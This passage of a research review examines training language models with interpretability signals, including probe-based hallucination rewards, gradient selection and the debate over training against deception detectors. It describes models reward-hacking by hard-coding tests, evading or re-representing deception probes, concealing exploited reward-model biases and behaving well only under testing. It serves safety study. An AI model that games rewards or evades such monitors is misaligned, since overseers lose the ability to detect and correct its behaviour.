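Deploying the trained model without the probes would give only the 10% reduction. The largest part of the total reduction comes from inserting revisions into the answer as the model writes it. Correcting an early mistake makes the model less likely to build on it, and may make the model more careful in general.

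Much of the reduction in hallucinations is possible without reinforcement learning. Using the probes with the original Gemma and placing its revisions in the answers reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. Together, training and choosing among 32 candidates therefore added about 27 percentage points. A trained model whose revisions stayed outside the answer also reduced hallucinations by 31%.

The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when it placed revisions in the answer, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were not hallucinations. With 32 candidates per claim, the model corrected 22% of the hallucinations it caught, retracted 36% and failed to deal with the other 42%.

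The probes make the loop affordable. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818 and would have cost $344,064 if Gemini had checked each revision with web search. Goodfire's announcement, *Features as Rewards*, gives about $2,500 for all 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figure. Either way, the saving is large, although the developer also has to pay for Gemini to label the data for the probes.

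The researchers checked for several side effects. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become less informative. When revisions appeared in the answer, the number fell to 59.1. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers without revisions and chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them. Scores on most of the ten benchmarks stayed within a point of the original, but MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, so Goodfire's claim of no degradation seems slightly too generous.

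Training also affected claims that were already correct. Prasad and colleagues compared the two models' token probabilities and found that they diverged 10–20% more on hallucinated claims than on supported ones, though this varied a lot between seeds. They take this as some evidence of a targeted change, but it also means that predictions on supported claims changed nearly as much. In rare cases, repeated or severe revisions caused the rest of an answer to degenerate.

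Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so any consistent mistake in its fact-checking could count as an improvement. The researchers audited a sample of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

RLFR rewards a behaviour without selecting which lessons the model learns from a single example. Each revision gets one score, so training reinforces everything in a highly scored revision, including its tone and phrasing. If the model happened to write its best corrections in pirate speech, RLFR would teach it to use pirate speech when correcting claims, unless the legibility or relevance score penalised this.

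### A choice at every example

Goodfire's essay on intentional design proposes a loop that would make this selection. A language model with a written constitution would read the labelled parts of each example's gradient and decide which to keep. An algorithm would then change the update to match before training moved on to the next example.

The essay distinguishes this from Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to revise responses or choose between them before ordinary training on the results. In the proposed loop, the constitution would also affect what the model learns from an unchanged response. For the pirate text, the reviewing model might keep the parts for arithmetic, discard pirate speech and ignore the phrases that begin with "So".

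Making the choice separately for each example allows the same feature to be strengthened in some cases and weakened in others, which one rule for the whole dataset cannot do. For example, a feature for refusal might be worth strengthening when the prompt asks for help with a weapon and weakening when it asks for ordinary medical advice.

Goodfire says that algorithms for this kind of selection exist, but the essay does not describe one. Reward shaping on Dolci is a partial solution, because a person chooses the unwanted concepts once, before training, and the correction applies to everything the model learns from a pair.

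A developer could try to build the loop from preventative steering. Whenever the reviewer rejected a feature, the developer would add that feature's direction to the activations while training on that example. The developer would have to match the steering strength to each example, and the direction would have to produce the trait as well as detect it.

The reviewer's reading would probably be affordable. If each list of features took up 1,000 tokens, one pass over Dolci's preference pairs would mean reading about 260 million tokens. In the OLMo 2 study, GPT-5-mini rated an even larger set of pairs for $500. The quality of the lists is a harder problem, because the gradient scores can have the wrong sign. Even a reviewer with perfect judgement could then discard something the model was never going to learn.

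### Reweighting the data during a run

Patterning could also become a closed loop. Wang and Murfet have so far changed the data only before training. An online version would pause training at intervals, estimate susceptibilities around the model's current parameters, compute new weights for the examples and resume training.

Frequent measurement would help because patterning's formula is accurate only for small changes. Suppose reweighting by h changes a structure by h − h²/4, and we want a change of 0.75. The slope at the start is 1, so the formula gives h = 0.75, which produces a change of only 0.61. If we measure again there, the slope is 0.625, and the formula gives a further 0.225 to add to h. This brings the total change to 0.74.

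In real training, the second adjustment would act on a model that had already learned from the first, so the timing of an adjustment could matter as much as its size. Wang and Murfet compare patterning to the development of an organism, where a small chemical change at the right moment can decide what a cell becomes. The same change may do little once the structure has formed. Truong's objection that susceptibilities may not predict what happens when training continues would also apply to an online loop.

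The immediate obstacle is compute. Measuring ten updates as precisely as the reward model was measured would take about 20,000 GPU-hours. An online method might work with rougher estimates, since later measurements could correct earlier errors, but someone would have to show that the errors do not build up.

### Correcting a model built from concepts

A developer can build named concepts into a model from the start instead of interpreting an ordinary model after training. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company built this way. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens instead of predicting only the next one. Guide Labs used an automatic system to label over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts, and trained the model to represent those concepts.

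The concepts sit between the transformer and the layer that produces scores for each possible token. In simplified form, the score for token y is

score(y) = Σ_c a_c (e_c · w_y) + (u + r) · w_y

where a_c is the strength of concept c, e_c is its direction and w_y holds the output weights for the token. The vector u contains concepts that the model discovered without labels, and r is whatever remains. If pirate speech contributes 2 to the score for "matey", setting that concept to zero divides the token's odds by e², or about 7.4, relative to a token that the concept does not affect.

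Guide Labs describes a loop for its own model in which a user finds the concepts behind an output, retrieves similar training data, strengthens or weakens a concept and checks the new output, all without retraining. The company also reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

The link to the training data is weaker than the link to the concepts. Steerling-8B retrieves examples that resemble its output, but resemblance does not show that an example caused the output. The correction also doesn't change the weights, so what the model learned is still there when the user stops applying the correction. Pirate speech could also partly survive in u or r, which have no readable labels. A developer who wants to change what the model learned can test the retrieved examples as candidate causes in another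 training run.

### Keeping the measurements accurate

A loop that runs during training has to measure a model that is changing. Goodfire considers this perhaps the most difficult problem for intentional design, because the meaning of a feature can drift and different parts of the model can adapt to one another. Suppose a probe measures pirate speech along a fixed direction, and training rotates the model's own pirate direction by 60 degrees. The probe would measure an activation of 4 along the new direction as 4 × cos 60° = 2. The loop would then record a 50% fall in pirate speech even though the amount had not changed, and might weaken its intervention.

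How fast features drift seems to depend on the training. When Bhalla and colleagues steered on chosen responses during training, the refusal direction lost some of its effect on their models. In Fel and colleagues' bird classifier, the background direction moved away from the one they penalised. By contrast, Prasad and colleagues' reward probes selected revisions about as well using the trained model's activations as using the original's, although they tested this with one seed.

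A developer could watch for drift by testing each probe at intervals on a fixed set of labelled texts, and retraining it when accuracy falls. Retraining is quick for a single concept direction, but a retrained SAE has different features, so the developer would also have to label them again and work out which correspond to features already in use. Steerling-8B's approach might keep the meanings of its directions more stable, since it trains them on concept labels, but further training without those labels could still change the meanings.

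Long responses cause a different difficulty. A model writes by sampling one token at a time, and a gradient cannot pass through a random choice between tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids this with the identity

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y | x)]

which uses the value of the reward r but not its gradient. This is why RLFR can use a probe on a frozen copy as the source of its reward. But the formula multiplies the gradient for every token in a response by the same reward, whether or not that token helped to earn it. If a good response happens to contain a "So" phrase, its gradient strengthens the phrase too. The effect may cancel over many responses, but decomposing one response's gradient will not show whether it does.

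The volume of data also grows quickly. An SAE with 65,000 features produces 650 million activation values at a single layer for a 10,000-token response, although most are zero. RLFR keeps the task manageable by scoring short revisions of individual claims. This approach would be harder to use for behaviours that only become clear over a whole response, such as a plan that goes wrong after many steps.

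The whole loop has to take little enough compute to repeat. If one measurement takes m times as much compute as a training step, measuring every k steps adds a fraction m/k to the compute of the training run. A gradient decomposition that takes as much compute as a step would add only 2% if done every 50 steps. But in Fel and colleagues' small simulation, intervals of 20 steps were already long enough for the unwanted input to return by another route. The right interval depends on how fast the model changes, which a developer may not know until the loop is running.

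## Checking the result when interpretability tools were used in training

When a probe's readings fall during training, the model may have less of the trait the probe measures, or the probe may have become worse at detecting it. A developer needs evidence from a source other than the probe to tell which has happened.

Let p be the true share of a model's answers that contain pirate speech, s the share of those answers that the probe flags, and q the share of plain answers that it flags by mistake. The probe then flags a share

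f = sp + q(1 − p)

of all answers. Suppose q = 0, and before training the model talks like a pirate in 40% of answers and the probe catches 90% of them, so f is 36%. After training, f is 9%. If the probe still catches 90%, pirate speech has fallen to 10% of answers. But f would also be 9% if pirate speech were still at 40% and the probe now caught only 22.5% of it. To settle the matter, people could label answers from the trained model until they had a hundred with pirate speech, then count how many the probe flags. If s is still 90%, this estimate has a standard error of 3 points.

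### What to measure

The developer should measure the target behaviour on prompts that were not used to choose the intervention. Some of these should resemble the training prompts, because traits suppressed by inoculation can return on such prompts. The formatting experiments on Dolci showed that related behaviours need testing too. Tests of general ability should include the skill the data were meant to teach.

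The last thing to test is the probe itself. If it misses an answer that people recognise as pirate speech, the developer can run that text through both the original model and the trained one. If the probe flags the text only in the original model, the trained model now represents pirate speech differently. If the probe flags it in neither, the trained model has probably started to write in a way that the probe never detected.

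### A short protocol

1. Before training, write down which behaviours to measure, how large a change would count as success, and which interpretability tools will play no part in training.
2. Train an untreated model from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. Ordinary training can also make a probe less accurate, so it is not enough to compare the treated model with its starting point.
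3. Repeat both runs with several seeds. If the rate of a behaviour has a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, the difference between one treated and one untreated run can have a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points. With five runs of each, the figure for the difference in averages falls to at most 1.9.
4. Plant a known trait in part of the data, and ask someone who does not know what it is to find and remove it with the same tools.
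5. Have people or a separate model score the answers without knowing which run produced them.
6. Test the original probe on labelled answers from every run. Then train a new probe on some of the labels and test it on the rest.

Developers can practise the planted-trait test on an existing model. Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing this, and has released the model with its training data. Traits that arise by accident are probably harder to find than planted ones, so a tool that fails this test is inadequate, and even one that passes may miss real problems.

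*Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to stop models from cheating on coding tasks, includes another useful control, a model trained where cheating was impossible. This shows how well the model could have learned the task without cheating. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that a model trained with interpretability tools deserves no more trust than the version from before that training, so evaluators should test the earlier version and the company should release both. Keeping the earlier version is easy, but testing it cannot reveal problems that the later training introduced.

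### The objection to training against a detector

Many AI safety researchers think developers should not train on interpretability signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers would no longer be able to tell what a model is doing when they most need to know. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both and agrees with them about straightforward uses in language models.

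An invented example shows how both of Yudkowsky's effects can happen at once. Suppose a model answers honestly 69% of the time, cheats in a way that a probe detects 30% of the time, and cheats in a way the probe misses 1% of the time. The reward multiplies the odds of cheating by 10, and a penalty divides the odds of detected cheating by 100. The exponential tilt used earlier for goblins then gives:

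| Training | Honest | Detected cheating | Undetected cheating | Share of cheating that the probe catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Reward only | 18% | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| Reward and probe penalty | 84% | 4% | 12% | 23% |

The penalty reduces cheating from 82% of answers to 16%. But undetected cheating becomes four times as common, and a developer who relied on the probe would think the model cheats only 4% of the time.

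The objection also concerns how developers would check a model after using interpretability tools to train it. Behavioural tests can miss a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it, and Barez and colleagues give deceptive models as a reason to study internal mechanisms. Some researchers therefore want to reserve interpretability for auditing finished models. A reply to Neel Nanda in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) puts the argument in terms of cause and effect. Developers who train on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check its activations. If they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they have no earlier cause to check.

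Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, thinks the risk is real but wants more research. All training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on answers but forbid those based on activations. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. His critics worry that developers will adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda replies that other researchers could easily test for this.

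### Choosing parts of an update

Penalising a model based on a detector's reading rewards the model for lowering that reading. Goodfire instead proposes that a reviewer choose which labelled parts of a gradient to keep and which to discard. The reading is then not part of the loss, so no term directly rewards the model for lowering it.

This difference is real, but it does not remove the pressure to learn the trait. If the data still reward pirate speech and the reviewer discards every part labelled "pirate", training can build pirate speech from parts with no label or a misleading one. The SAE in the Dolci forecasts left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained, which gives some idea of how much room there might be for this. Goodfire acknowledges the problem for simple projections and says that in its own experiments it has found ways to modify the gradient that training has not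 yet got around, but the essay does not describe those experiments.

Developers can also create the pressure themselves, for example by trying twenty versions of an intervention and keeping the one with the fewest unwanted features on its list. This favours models without unwanted features, but also models that have some the list misses.

Nanda argues that training follows the path of least resistance. If a model can do a task well only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If there is another good way to do the task, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning the alternative. He therefore expects these techniques to work best at choosing between ways to generalise, as concept ablation did with insecure code.

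### Probes on a frozen copy

RLFR's reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model cannot raise its reward by changing how it represents the same text.

Goodfire says this approach held up over billions of tokens of training, and that "surprisingly" the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is less surprising given that Prasad and colleagues never trained directly for or against the probes that detect hallucinations, since the rewards came from separate probes for revisions. The reward probes also kept working on the trained model's activations, which is more relevant evidence, but that test used one seed and one behaviour. It also tested only how the probes rank revisions, and a probe's scores could become too high or too low without changing the ranking.

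Reducing hallucination may be an unusually favourable case, since a model can usually retract a claim it is unsure about. Prasad and colleagues say that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and that this might change with more training.

A frozen copy also doesn't prevent text from scoring well for the wrong reasons. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to reach a target number using arithmetic on three or four given numbers. A probe for correct solutions had an AUC of 0.98, meaning it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 98% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, but using the same probe as the only reward lowered accuracy by 25 points, because the model learned stylistic habits that correlated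 with correct answers in the probe's training data.

The students' probe read the activations of the model being trained, not those of a frozen copy, but a probe on a frozen copy would be misled by the same style. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer prevented the collapse, though the gain in accuracy was too small to be significant. RLFR instead multiplies its probe scores by legibility and relevance, which do not establish whether a claim is true. The project is a course report on one very small model and one task, and the students did not repeat the reward experiments on their 1.5-billion-parameter model. It shows that a very accurate probe can fail as a reward, but gives little evidence of how often this would happen in larger models.

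### When a probe penalty produces honesty

In a more thorough test, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026, *The Obfuscation Atlas*) trained models on coding tasks that a model could pass by hard-coding the test cases, and penalised answers that a deception probe flagged. Some models became honest. Others kept cheating, and either wrote text that the probe missed or came to represent the deception differently.

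*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that training was much more likely to produce honest models when the researchers increased both the probe penalty and the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. When both penalties were high enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study.

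The invented example behaves similarly. Doubling the KL penalty halves the effect of the reward on the log-odds, so the reward multiplies the odds of cheating by √10 instead of 10. If we also double the probe penalty, it still divides the odds of detected cheating by 100. The model is then honest 94% of the time, and undetected cheating falls from 12% to 4%. But the probe still catches only 23% of the remaining cheating, so it can be a poor monitor even when the penalty works well.

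The review also reports that deception probes can stop working even when developers keep interpretability out of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe penalty, reduced the AUC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The models had apparently come to represent hard-coding as honest. Adding the penalty did not increase this drift. A new probe, trained on examples from the coding task, still separated cheating from honest answers perfectly. A developer whose probe fails in this way may therefore be able to replace it, but only with labelled examples of the behaviour.

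Results also depend on whether the model has an honest way to earn the reward. In an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that the review describes, models were rewarded for harmful answers that a probe missed, and not for honest ones. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models read identical text, so training had changed the activations themselves. In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, models could solve the coding problems properly, and a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating in every run. A minority of those runs still showed signs of evasion.

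### Byrnes's conditional defence

Byrnes thinks a reward could safely depend on interpretability if it could not directly change what the interpretability tool reads. His example is the human brain, which he thinks stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an innate reaction, which then changes what we want. The reaction does not directly change the belief, so it does not push us to hide our friend's suffering from ourselves.

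In February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, and a probe detects only one of them. If the system happened to try the undetected plan, the reward would make that plan more likely in future, though it would not have created it. Undetected cheating grows in the same way in the invented example. Byrnes still considers his design much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, though he says it may not work.

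Language models have no such separation between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to create one, so that rewards from interpretability tools change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and that the model might still find a less direct way to defeat the tool.

### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, to avoid losing an independent check on the result. Training needs methods that take little compute, such as SAEs and parameter decomposition. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so testing can use slower methods, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) and AI agents that investigate a model for a long time.

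Checking a model with tools that were not used in training works only if they fail in different cases from the tools that were. If each set misses 20% of bad behaviour and their failures are independent, both will miss 4%. If they miss the same cases, both will miss 20%, and the second set adds nothing. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different they can be. It is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships. Nanda says he does not know whether training against a probe would also break activation oracles.

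The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a stricter rule, which the review adopts as its red line, that developers should keep some measure of alignment for validation and never train on anything remotely similar to it. It is hard to know what counts as similar, because two tools might share blind spots from the start, or might start with different ones and deteriorate together under training.

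Retraining a probe as the model changes may also remove the independent check. Nanda worries that repeatedly retraining the probe would eventually produce a model that no probe works on, whereas after training against a fixed probe, a developer could probably still train a new one. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, however, periodically retraining the probe made little difference to how often models became honest.

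Researchers could test this directly by planting a trait in a model and training against one tool until it no longer reliably detects the trait. They could then compare how much of the trait the reserved tools detect in that model and in an untreated one. Goodfire describes all the proposed solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.
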